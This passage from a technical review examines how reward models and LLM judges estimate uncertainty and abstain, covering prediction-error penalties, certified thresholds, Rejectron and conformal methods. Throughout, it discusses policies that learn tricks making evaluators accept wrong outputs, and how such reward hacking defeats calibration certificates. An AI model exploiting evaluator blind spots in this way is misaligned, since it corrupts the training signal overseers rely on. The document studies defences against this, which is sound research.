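$$\mathrm{RS}=\frac{CT}{T+0.2F}-\frac{CF}{F+0.2T}$$

$T$ and $F$ are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions made with confidence. Suppose a reward model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and is confident about 60 of the 80 it gets right and 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its ranking score is 0.58, which would fall to 0.40 if it were confident about every pair.

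The comparison covered three preference datasets and language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, although the adapters and dropout were too computationally demanding to run above 4 billion. The Bayesian final layer had the highest score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on one dataset.

The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian layer and the small networks use fixed embeddings, and both improved substantially when those embeddings came from a reward model already trained on about 26 million comparisons. With embeddings from a general-purpose language model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which can adjust the model's internal features. Yang, Stante and colleagues attribute the diminishing gains from larger models to overconfidence.

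Calibration was reasonable for all four methods. *RewardUQ* reports that predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average, and that the corresponding error for the intervals' bounds stayed below 4 points. But the measure for the bounds penalises only intervals that are too narrow, so an interval from 0 to 1 would have no error even though it gives no information about which response is better.

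All these tests used RewardBench, a fixed set of comparisons, and involved no reinforcement learning. Yang, Stante and colleagues chose this design to measure the uncertainty estimates without the complications of a training run. The results therefore can't show whether the ranking would hold for outputs that a policy had learned to produce because they scored well. Shared errors are most dangerous on such outputs, and a fixed benchmark may contain few outputs of this kind.

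### Predicting the reward model's features

Another signal is prediction error, which comes from research on exploration in reinforcement learning. To make an agent explore, researchers train a second network to predict some function of what the agent observes and reward the agent where the prediction is poor, because a large error suggests that the observation is new. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead penalise a response when the error is large.

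Their target is the reward model's own hidden state after its tenth layer, $T(x,y)$. They sample ordinary responses from the policy and train a predictor network $P$ to reproduce the hidden state for each. This takes prompts but no labels, and they used at most 5,000 examples. When choosing among $n$ new responses, they score each one as

$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

after putting the reward and the prediction error on the same scale. The predictor is simpler than the reward model but not tiny, with ten layers of the same width. Computing the signal costs about as much as computing the reward, and the two calculations can run in parallel.

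Lower prediction error can also make a predictor less useful. Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones on ordinary responses, but led to slightly worse selections. A predictor that can reproduce the reward model's computation on new inputs no longer makes the errors that would flag them. The predictor's target matters too. When Yu and colleagues used a randomly initialised network as the target, as one standard exploration method does, accuracy with 512 samples was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when the target was the reward model's features and the penalty strength was the same.

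The main experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The predictor was trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but was also tested on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table shows how often the selected response was correct.

| Test set | Reward only, best n | Reward only, n = 512 | Penalty only, n = 512 | Both, n = 512 |
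|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination prevented most of the loss from overoptimisation and did better than the reward model alone did at any sample size. But the penalty alone was within a point of the combination, so most of the benefit came from choosing typical responses, regardless of their reward model scores. On the two harder sets, the penalty alone did better than the combination.

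### When the penalty works better alone

The BigBench-Hard result suggests that subtracting a penalty is a poor substitute for abstention when the evaluator is unreliable on a whole task. With 512 samples, the response the reward model scored highest was almost always wrong. Subtracting the penalty partly offset the reward, but the reward's remaining influence still halved the accuracy.

A penalty can change which response is chosen only if it differs between responses. If a prompt is so unfamiliar that all 512 responses have large prediction errors of similar size, the penalty hardly affects their ranking, which then depends mainly on the unreliable reward. An evaluator that abstained above a fixed level of error would discard the reward for every response to that prompt. Yu and colleagues did not test such a rule, so it is unknown whether the prediction error on BigBench-Hard would have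 been high enough to trigger it.

Choosing the most typical response, using the penalty alone, also did better than choosing at random. It reached 22.1% accuracy on BigBench-Hard. Random choice could not have exceeded 17.3%, the reward model's best result over all sample sizes, because those sizes include a single sample, where every method returns the same random response. The penalty evidently contained some information about whether a response was correct, although nobody had trained it on correct answers.

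Formatting probably explains part of this. The prompt required the policy to give its final answer in a particular form. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some lack the required form, and the penalty filters those out. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution without the required final line first out of 1,000, and adding the penalty moved it to 996th. A short program that checks for the final line could have rejected the same response using very little compute. The experiment therefore shows that unfamiliarity was associated with wrong or badly formatted answers on these tasks, but this may not hold on others.

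Yu and colleagues also prove that their method improves on best-of-n in a simplified model. They divide the directions in embedding space into familiar ones, where the reward model is exactly right, and unfamiliar ones, where it may be wrong. They assume that true quality depends only on the familiar directions, so an unfamiliar feature can mislead the reward model but can never make an answer better. The proof therefore does not cover cases where a new approach improves the answer.

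### High likelihood for foreign data

A possibly simpler method is to train a generative model on familiar inputs and flag any input to which it assigns low likelihood. For text, a language model could compute the likelihood in a single pass. A serious problem is that these models can assign high likelihood to unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

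One reason is that an input can have a high probability density without being typical. Take 1,000 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The all-zero point has the highest density, but nearly every real sample has a sum of squares between 850 and 1,150. Unfamiliar data with a standard deviation of 0.5 would have a sum of squares near 250. Its log-likelihood would be about 375 nats higher than a typical sample's, although the model would practically never generate anything like it. Nalisnick and colleagues give a similar explanation for the house numbers, which vary less than the training photographs.

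Repetitive text may be the equivalent in language. After a few repetitions of a heading, a language model can easily predict the next one, so the response can have a high likelihood per token. The policy that Yang and colleagues trained with rubrics ended up writing repeated headings and placeholder lists, and a likelihood test might have passed these as ordinary. Flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones would help in such cases, but it would miss an unfamiliar input with an average likelihood.

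### New answers, good and bad

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not distinguish good inputs from bad ones. Suppose a policy discovers a correct proof method absent from the evaluator's training data, and also a phrase that makes the evaluator accept wrong proofs. If the two are equally far from the training data, any distance threshold flags both or neither. If the correct method makes up 6% of the policy's outputs and the trick 4%, abstaining on both would prevent the false acceptances but also withhold scores from a larger number of good answers.

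Abstention could still be the right choice, since the evaluator has no evidence about either kind. But the number of abstentions is then a poor measure of how much the policy is cheating. The Gaussian process became more uncertain about summaries while the reward model was still accurate, which shows how a change in the outputs can look like a failure of the evaluator.

Whether a response counts as new depends on the reference data. Zhang and colleagues compare it with the reward model's training data, which is the right comparison for judging whether the evaluator has relevant evidence. Yu and colleagues use the starting policy's ordinary responses as a convenient stand-in for that data. If the policy often makes a mistake that is absent from the reward model's training data, their predictor will learn to classify the mistake as familiar. The predictor may also flag better solutions that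 the policy learns through reinforcement learning. Distinguishing an improvement from a trick requires gold scores from a person or a stronger evaluator for some of the flagged outputs.

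## Choosing when to abstain

An evaluator needs a threshold at which it stops scoring in order to act on a signal of uncertainty. A developer can set this threshold by comparing the harm from each kind of mistake with the harm from abstaining. Or the developer can fix a maximum error rate and use labelled examples to find a threshold that keeps errors within that limit.

### Weighing the costs

Under the classic loss-based rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, an evaluator abstains when every verdict has a higher expected loss than abstaining.

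Suppose a false acceptance has a loss of 10, a false rejection has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of 0.5. If $p$ is the probability that an output is correct, accepting it has an expected loss of $10(1-p)$ and rejecting it has an expected loss of $p$.

| Probability correct | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of abstaining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Reject |
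| 70% | 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Abstain |
| 93% | 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.5 | Abstain |
| 98% | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.5 | Accept |

The evaluator should accept when $p$ is at least 0.95, reject when it is 0.5 or below, and abstain in between. If it could not abstain, it would accept whenever $p$ was above 10/11, or about 0.91. At that threshold, accepting and rejecting each have an expected loss of about 0.91, so abstaining is never worthwhile if its loss is higher than that.

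The harm from an abstention or a false acceptance is hard to estimate during training. It depends on how much the policy would have learned from the missing score, and on whether the policy can learn to trigger the same false acceptance again.

The rule also needs an accurate $p$. If an evaluator is right only 85% of the time when it reports 97% confidence, accepting those outputs gives an average loss of 1.5, three times the loss from abstaining. $p$ also depends on how often the policy's outputs are correct. Suppose the evaluator finds evidence that is 19 times as likely for a correct output as for a wrong one. If half of the policy's outputs are correct, $p$ is 0.95 and the evaluator should accept. On a hard prompt where only a tenth are correct, the same evidence gives a $p$ of 0.68, and the evaluator should abstain.

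### Risk and coverage

A developer who cannot put numbers on the costs can still choose between error rates. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed the trade-off between risk and coverage in 2010, and Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017. Let $a(x)$ be 1 if the evaluator scores input $x$ and 0 if it abstains, and let $\ell(x)$ be 1 if its verdict would be wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

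$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb{E}[a(x)]\qquad\text{selective risk}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(x)\,a(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[a(x)]}$$

An evaluator that misjudges 10 outputs in 100 would, with a perfect signal, abstain on exactly those 10, giving 90% coverage and no risk. If the signal were unrelated to its errors, the risk would stay near 10% however often it abstained. Most real signals fall between these extremes, and moving the abstention threshold traces a curve of risk against coverage.

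Selective risk counts false acceptances and false rejections equally, so a low value can hide a high error rate among accepted outputs. Suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 outputs, accepts 200 and has a selective risk of 5%. If all 50 errors are false acceptances, a quarter of the outputs that training reinforces are bad. A developer who is mainly worried about false acceptances should therefore measure the error rate among accepted outputs separately.

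### Certifying a threshold

To certify a threshold, a developer collects gold labels for a random sample of inputs, called the calibration set, and counts the errors among those the evaluator would score. The observed error rate could be low by luck, so the developer computes an upper bound on the true rate.

Suppose the evaluator accepts 300 labelled outputs and all of them turn out to be correct. If the true error rate among accepted outputs were $r$, the chance of seeing no errors would be $(1-r)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $r$ is about 1%, so the developer can state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For $k$ errors among $n$ scored items, the general form (the Clopper-Pearson bound) is

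$$\bar{R}=\max\{r:\Pr(\mathrm{Bin}(n,r)\le k)\ge\delta\}$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,r)$ is the number of errors in $n$ independent trials with error rate $r$, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. Three errors in 300 give a bound of about 2.6%. A bound of 0.1% would require nearly 3,000 scored items without an error, and items on which the evaluator abstains don't count towards this total.

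Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one invalidates this calculation, because that threshold may have done well by chance. The simplest correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds tried. With 100 thresholds, the bound from 300 error-free items rises from 1% to 2.5%.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids most of that penalty. The developer starts with the strictest threshold, loosens it in steps decided in advance, and keeps the last one before the bound exceeds the target. Suppose the true risk first exceeds the target at the seventh step. The developer can end up with a bad threshold only if the seventh passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ no matter how many other thresholds the developer tries.

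### Judging pairs of responses

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this to LLM judges that choose the better of two responses. The gold label is the majority preference of human annotators, or the annotator's preference where the dataset has only one.

Deciding when to abstain first requires a measure of the judge's confidence. The judge's own probabilities are too high, so the method prompts it five times, each time with a different set of five examples of human preferences, and averages the probabilities. When the sets come from five different annotators, the judge is meant to imitate those people. On one dataset of assistant replies, this reduced GPT-4's calibration error from 21.7% to 9.5%. Examples with random labels also reduced the error, to 11.3%, so most of the improvement apparently came from averaging over varied prompts.

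They then calibrate three judges in order, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They set the first judge's confidence threshold by fixed-sequence testing on the calibration set, the second's on the items on which the first abstained, and the third's on the items on which both abstained. Each judge gets a third of $\delta$, so the chance that any of the three thresholds is bad is at most $\delta$. For a new pair, the first judge whose confidence meets its threshold gives the verdict, and the system abstains if none does.

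Jung and colleagues set $\delta$ to 10% and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. The calibration set had 500 pairs for the first two rows below and 392 for the third.

| Task | Target agreement with people | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
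| Auto-J, a benchmark for judges | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

On Chatbot Arena, agreement averaged 85.8% on the pairs the system judged, while GPT-4 without abstention reached 77.8%. The upper bound was essential to meeting the target reliably. When Jung and colleagues instead chose the loosest threshold at which GPT-4's observed disagreement on the summaries was below 10%, only 47.5% of splits met the target. Coverage was 57.7%, so removing the bound gained very little.

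The system tended to abstain where people disagreed. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new annotations for each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer when the system had abstained, compared with 90.2% when it had given a verdict. Much of the uncertainty is therefore probably aleatoric. A system that detects divided opinion can meet its target on ordinary conversations without being able to detect an unfamiliar input.

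### Two thresholds for factual answers

Badshah and colleagues' judge, which can search the web before it abstains, needs one threshold for its verdict from memory and another for its verdict after the search. If $q$ is the probability that the judge assigns to True, its uncertainty is the entropy

$$U=-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)$$

which is highest at $q=0.5$. At each stage, the judge gives its verdict only if $U$ is below that stage's threshold. The second stage adds the top three search results to the prompt.

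For calibration, Badshah and colleagues run both stages on every labelled answer and try all pairs of observed uncertainty values. Among the pairs whose upper bound on error is below the target, they choose the one with the highest coverage. The bound pools the errors from both stages. The table shows averages over 100 splits, with about 1,000 answers for calibration and $\delta$ at 5%. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both wrote and judged the answers.

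| Question set | Error at 10% target | Coverage at 10% target | Error at 20% target | Coverage at 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 8% | 63% | 16% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 5% | 2% | 18% | 82% |
| PopQA | 9% | 87% | 12% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 4% | 18% | 74% |

At a target of 5%, coverage was 12% on TriviaQA and zero on the other three datasets. A better uncertainty signal, from a small adapter trained to predict whether the judge's verdict was correct, raised coverage from zero to 71% on PopQA at the 5% target and from 4% to 44% on HotpotQA at the 10% target.

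The second stage accounts for much of the coverage. With only the first stage, the judge covered 5% of HotpotQA answers at the 20% target. Running the second prompt with the space for search results left empty raised coverage to 57%, and including the results raised it to 74%. Most of the gain on HotpotQA therefore came from the different prompt, although Badshah and colleagues attribute it to the retrieved evidence.

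Strictly speaking, their main results are not certified, because the bound for each pair of thresholds does not account for the search over pairs. With 1,000 calibration answers there can be a million pairs, so the simple correction for this search allows each pair's bound only a 1-in-20-million chance of being wrong. At the 20% target, this correction reduced coverage from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. Coverage fell only to 93% on TriviaQA and did not change on PopQA.

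Badshah and colleagues prefer the uncorrected thresholds in practice, arguing that the correction is far too cautious because neighbouring pairs of thresholds select almost the same answers. Average error stayed at or below the target in every configuration, but this does not show how many individual splits exceeded the target. A developer could avoid most of the extra caution by choosing the pair on one set of labelled answers and certifying it on another, which requires only one test. They could also calibrate the two stages in turn, as Jung and colleagues do, but each stage would then have to meet the target separately.

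### More than two candidates

Best-of-n sampling requires an evaluator to choose among many responses. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that a judge's confidence becomes less informative as the number of candidates grows, because the judge has to divide its probability among all of them. They measured how often a judge agreed with people at different confidence thresholds. A stricter threshold should raise agreement, but when a 72-billion-parameter judge chose among 5 summaries, the stricter threshold gave lower agreement in 14% of pairs of thresholds. With 20 summaries, it did so in 34% of pairs.

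Their method has two stages:

1. For each calibration prompt, the developer records where the judge ranks the response that people prefer. If that response is in the top three for 90% of prompts (strictly, very slightly more), the system shortlists the judge's top three for every new prompt.
2. The system measures the margin between the judge's first choice and its nearest rival on the shortlist. If the margin exceeds a threshold, the system returns the first choice, and otherwise it abstains. Fixed-sequence testing sets this threshold, using only calibration prompts whose shortlist contains the preferred response.

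If each stage succeeds at least 90% of the time, overall agreement should be at least $0.9\times0.9=81\%$, provided that shortlist misses are no more common among the prompts that the second stage accepts than among all prompts. Li and colleagues assume this and support it with experiments. The first stage limits misses to 10% of all prompts, but without the assumption, they could all be among the accepted ones. At a coverage of 64%, misses could then affect up to 15.6% of accepted prompts, and the guarantee would fall to about 76%.

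With ten candidates and a 120-billion-parameter judge, agreement without abstention was 54–60% across four datasets. The two-stage method with the best-performing confidence measure covered 64–72% of prompts. Agreement on those prompts was 88–90%, well above the 81% target, and 95–97% of splits met the target. A single-stage version with the same measure covered 50–58% of prompts, and only 72–79% of splits met the target.

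Li and colleagues attribute the single-stage failures to the unreliable order of the confidence scores. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, raise the same concern about Jung and colleagues' method and train a separate confidence estimator to address it. A poor order reduces coverage because the search stops early, but it should not invalidate the certificate. The argument for fixed-sequence testing requires the thresholds to be tested in a fixed order, but risk need not rise steadily along that order.

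Some other detail of the single-stage procedure may therefore explain the failures. The reported figures are also inconsistent. In one single-stage configuration, agreement averaged 74% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, yet 47.6% of splits reportedly reached 81%. With that average and standard deviation, at most about 11% could have. The comparison between the two methods therefore needs independent confirmation.

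### What would the best signal be?

Certification works with any signal, but a better signal gives higher coverage for the same risk. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the best possible signal from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that a classifier's prediction is correct and that it is wrong. The best signal is the likelihood ratio

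$$s(x)=\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

where $p_c$ is the distribution of inputs that the classifier gets right and $p_w$ the distribution of those it gets wrong. Among all rules that discard the same share of correct predictions, a threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest wrong ones. It ranks inputs in the same order as the probability of being correct, so it agrees with Chow's rule.

This is a reason to prefer signals that use examples of the evaluator's mistakes. Heng and Soh therefore compare an input's distance $u$ to the nearest examples that the classifier got right with its distance $v$ to the nearest examples that it got wrong. In the simplest version, the score is $\log(v/u)$.

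They tested this under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the set of possible labels does not, as when a classifier trained on photographs has to recognise sketches. Their measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, rescaled so that 0 is a perfect signal and 1 is no better than abstaining at random. For an image classifier tested on ImageNet and six shifted versions of it, ordinary nearest-neighbour distance averaged 0.474 and the new score averaged 0.225. Combining the new score with the gap between the classifier's top two class scores reduced the average to 0.163. The energy score averaged 1.15, which is worse than abstaining at random.

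The gains were much smaller for text. On shifted product reviews, the classifier's highest class probability scored 0.401, and the best combination scored 0.387. Heng and Soh did not test LLM judges or reward models.

The distance score can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs, because an input at distance 100 from both kinds of example scores 0, the same as an input at distance 1 from both. The true likelihood ratio would reflect the evaluator's errors on distant inputs, but the score estimates that ratio without any examples of such inputs. A developer concerned about new exploits would need to add a separate limit on distance.

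### When the inputs change

These certificates all assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data, or at least that errors among scored inputs are no more frequent than they were in calibration. Moderate changes in distribution can be harmless. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on responses from some chat models and tested them on responses from others. At a target of 85%, agreement was 85.2%, and 91% of splits still met the target, although coverage was only 55.4%. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches on two of the question sets three months later, using the old thresholds, and average error stayed below the target.

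But nobody had trained those chat models to score well with the judges, and Badshah and colleagues changed only the search results. They state that any change to the task, the judge or the model that writes the answers requires recalibration. In reinforcement learning, that model changes with every update. Renewing a 1% certificate every 20 steps of a 600-step run would take 30 calibration sets, or about 9,000 accepted outputs with gold labels, even if the evaluator made no errors. The model would also keep changing between renewals.

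Suppose a developer certifies that a threshold keeps selective risk at or below 1%, and the policy then learns a trick that the evaluator always accepts with high confidence. Once the trick makes up 5% of the scored outputs, the selective risk is at least 5%, and nearly 6% if the evaluator still misjudges 1% of the rest. The abstention rate doesn't reveal that the bound has failed, because the evaluator is confident about the trick.

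## What can be guaranteed when the optimiser chooses the inputs

A certificate based on fixed calibration data can fail once a policy starts to favour outputs that the evaluator misjudges. Other guarantees hold even against an adversary who knows exactly how the evaluator works and chooses every input. They require strong assumptions about the correct scoring rule, and most set no limit on how often the evaluator can abstain on unfamiliar inputs.

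### Searching for disagreement

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies a classifier that labels inputs as positive or negative and may abstain. An evaluator that accepts or rejects outputs fits this description. A learner trains the classifier on $n$ correctly labelled inputs. An adversary who knows the training data, the classifier and the correct labels then picks $n$ test inputs. The learner sees these test inputs, without their labels, before deciding where to abstain.

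Their algorithm, Rejectron, trains an ordinary classifier $h$ and then repeats these steps:

1. It looks for another classifier $c$ of the same type that agrees with $h$ on every training input but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
2. If they disagree on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, it abstains wherever $c$ and $h$ differ, and returns to step 1.
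3. Otherwise it stops, and $h$ labels everything that remains.

Ordinary training can carry out the search in step 1. Rejectron builds a dataset in which each training input appears $n+1$ times with $h$'s label, and each remaining test input appears once with the opposite of $h$'s label. A classifier that minimises errors on this dataset is the required $c$, because disagreeing with $h$ on even one training input would add more errors than disagreeing with $h$ on every remaining test input could avoid. Each round removes more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

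Few errors remain because the search includes the correct rule among the classifiers it considers. That rule agrees with $h$ on the training inputs, so if $h$ were wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the remaining test inputs, the search would have found that disagreement and continued.

Rejectron abstains on few ordinary inputs because it never abstains on a training input. A rule built from a limited number of simple classifiers is unlikely to accept all $n$ training inputs but abstain on many new ones from the same distribution.

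Like Rejectron, an ensemble of reward models checks for disagreement among scoring functions that fit the same data. Rejectron searches the whole class of functions for the largest disagreement, but an ensemble compares only a few, which may share an error.

### Intervals on a line

Suppose an output is correct if its length lies within an unknown interval. In the training data, outputs of 200 and 300 words are correct, and outputs of 100 and 400 words are wrong. Every output from 200 to 300 words must then be correct, and every output below 100 or above 400 words must be wrong. The classifier can avoid all errors by abstaining between 100 and 200 words and between 300 and 400.

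If every training example is wrong, the correct interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training lengths. Abstaining in every gap would prevent errors but also reject almost every new output. If the learner can see the test inputs, it can abstain only in gaps that contain more than $k$ of them and label the rest as wrong. The correct interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner mislabels at most $k$ inputs. With 1,000 test inputs and $k=50$, the error rate is at most 5%, wherever the adversary places the inputs.

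A policy that has learned an exploit produces it often, and the resulting cluster of outputs is suspicious even if each one looks normal by itself. The evaluator therefore needs to see the unlabelled inputs before it fixes its abstention rule, because otherwise the rule could not take the cluster into account.

### How much data the bound needs

The size of the guarantee depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, because no interval can include the outer two of three points and exclude the middle one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of test inputs that $h$ mislabels and the share of ordinary inputs that Rejectron rejects are each at most

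$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

For intervals, with $\delta$ at 5%, the bound is 21% when $n$ is 1,000, 7.6% when it is 10,000 and 0.9% when it is a million. A linear classifier on the 4,096 features of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has a VC dimension of 4,097, so a bound of 5% would require about 90 million labelled outputs and as many test outputs. No algorithm can improve the rate in general. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the sum of errors and rejections cannot fall faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas without a shift in the inputs the error falls roughly as $d/n$.

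In return, the limit on errors holds for any test inputs. A developer could reuse the same labelled data for each new batch while the policy changed, provided they reran Rejectron on each one. A certificate from an ordinary calibration set would need new labels as the policy changed.

The guarantee assumes that the class contains the correct rule and that this rule doesn't change. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share $\eta$ of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee fewer errors and rejections than a constant times $\sqrt{\eta}$. When $\eta$ is 1%, this limit is on the order of 10%. Preference labels on which annotators agree only 60 to 75% of the time are probably too noisy for a useful bound, so an answer key would be more suitable.

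The bound also limits errors as a share of all test inputs, including those on which the evaluator abstains. If $\epsilon^*$ is 5% and the evaluator abstains on 90% of inputs, half of the scores it gives could be wrong.

The bound also doesn't limit how often the evaluator abstains on the policy's outputs. If they are all unfamiliar, the evaluator may score none of them. Goldwasser and colleagues do show that inputs at most $\Lambda$ times as likely as they were in training add at most $\Lambda$ times the ordinary rejection rate. For example, if the evaluator was trained on the starting policy's outputs and rejects 0.5% of them, it rejects at most 8% (16 × 0.5%) under best-of-16 sampling. Under a KL penalty, $\Lambda$ can be so large that this limit is meaningless.

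### A price for each abstention

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give every error a loss of 1 and every abstention a fixed loss of $\alpha$. Their method considers all the classifiers that fit the training data and chooses where to abstain so that the worst possible loss is as small as it can be. The average loss is then at most

$$\alpha\,\lvert P-Q\rvert_{\mathrm{TV}}+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}$$

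where $\lvert P-Q\rvert_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For intervals with $n=10{,}000$, a distance of 0.5 and $\alpha=0.1$, the bound is 0.056. Nearly all of that is the price of abstaining on the unfamiliar half.

The second term shrinks much faster than Rejectron's bound because the method does not have to limit rejections of ordinary inputs separately. For the linear classifier with 4,096 features, the term reaches 5% at about 3.8 million labelled outputs. However, this bound applies to the average loss over repeated draws of the data, while Rejectron's holds with high probability for a single draw.

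Both methods assume that training finds the best classifier in the class, but computing that classifier can be very hard. Even for linear classifiers, researchers believe that the general problem takes time exponential in the square root of the number of features. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by assuming that the training inputs follow a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian. Its algorithm looks for a polynomial whose squared value is much larger on the test inputs than that distribution would allow. It then discards the region where the polynomial is large, since almost everything there is unlike the training data.

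Goel and colleagues also improve learners that may refuse an entire test set when they detect a shift. Earlier versions could refuse because of a tiny shift, but theirs tolerate a moderate one. These results cover linear classifiers and combinations of them, decision trees, and logical formulas, but not neural networks. There is also little reason to expect a language model's embeddings to follow a Gaussian distribution.

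### Right, or "I don't know"

Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced a stricter standard in 2008, called "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. Each time, the learner must either answer correctly or abstain by outputting "I don't know", after which it is shown the answer. The aim is to limit how often it abstains.

A simple KWIK learner keeps every rule that fits the answers so far. It makes a prediction only when all of those rules give the same one, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". After each "I don't know" it receives the correct answer, which eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with $N$ possible rules abstains at most $N-1$ times.

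The number of abstentions can still be large. Suppose an answer is acceptable up to some unknown maximum length between 0 and 1,000 words, which gives 1,001 possible rules. If the true maximum is 1,000, an adversary can force 1,000 abstentions by asking about a one-word answer, then a two-word answer, and so on. A learner that instead always guesses what the majority of the remaining rules predict, and is told when it is wrong, makes at most nine mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. If length could be any real number, the adversary could force abstentions forever. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even intervals are impossible to learn in this setting.

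Allowing one mistake reduces the 1,000 abstentions to about 60. The learner follows the majority of the rules when fewer than 32 disagree, and otherwise abstains, so each abstention eliminates at least 32 rules and a wrong guess leaves fewer than 32. But someone must correct the mistake immediately, before training reinforces the misjudged output.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, included a broader version of this problem among eight research problems. They called it inductive ambiguity identification, meaning that a system should recognise when its training data do not determine how to classify an input, and ask a person. KWIK learning was one of the formal approaches they discussed.

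If a class contains many rules, some two will disagree about almost any new input. As Kalai and Kanade note, a learner that abstains whenever two rules disagree may therefore abstain on every input, even if the inputs come from the training distribution. Rejectron avoids this by ignoring disagreements that affect only a small share of the test inputs. It therefore accepts some errors, which KWIK learning does not allow.

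### Certificates for a changing policy

Protein designers train a predictor on measured sequences and then choose new sequences that it rates highly. Clara Fannjiang and colleagues call the resulting change in inputs "feedback covariate shift", because the training data influence which inputs come next. In *Conformal prediction under feedback covariate shift for biomolecular design* (2022), they adapt conformal prediction, which uses past errors to build a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. Their version gives more weight to past errors on inputs that the design process has made more likely.

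A similar calculation works for a policy because a language model can compute the probability of its own outputs. Suppose a developer has gold scores, not used in training, for 1,000 outputs from the starting policy, each with a proxy score of 0.5. If the policy has reached the optimum for $\beta=0.1$, each of these outputs has a weight of $e^{5}$, or about 148, and a new output with a proxy score of 1 has a weight of about 22,000. The new output then accounts for 12.9% of the total weight. For a 90% guarantee, the range is unlimited whenever the new output's share exceeds 10%, which amounts to an abstention.

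As optimisation strengthens, this certificate therefore remains valid but stops giving useful ranges. It requires accurate probability ratios and a starting policy that has some chance of producing every output the new policy can produce. The guarantee is an average over outputs, so it can hold overall but fail for a particular kind of output.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) sets an abstention threshold for a model that keeps learning while in use. A verifier checks the outputs, and the method aims to keep the failure rate among released outputs below a target. For each possible threshold, it keeps a running bet that the failure rate is below the target. The bet's value starts at 1. With a target of 10% and a stake of 0.5, each released output that passes multiplies the value by 1.05, and each one that fails multiplies it by 0.55.

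If the true failure rate is always at least 10%, the bet's expected value never rises, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A threshold whose bet reaches 20 is therefore certified with 95% confidence. Reaching 20 takes 62 passes in a row, whereas a single test at a sample size fixed in advance would need 29. With the additional data, the developer can check after every output, and earlier outputs can influence later ones.

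A successful bet shows only that the threshold has been safe at some point. A model could pass 1,000 checks and then learn an exploit, and the winnings from those checks would still count. The main theorem therefore also assumes a limit on how much the risk drifts after certification, and optimisation against an evaluator could violate that assumption. A variant of the method discards old certificates from time to time. The guarantee covers the verifier's verdicts, not the correctness of the outputs, so a wrongly accepted output counts as a pass.

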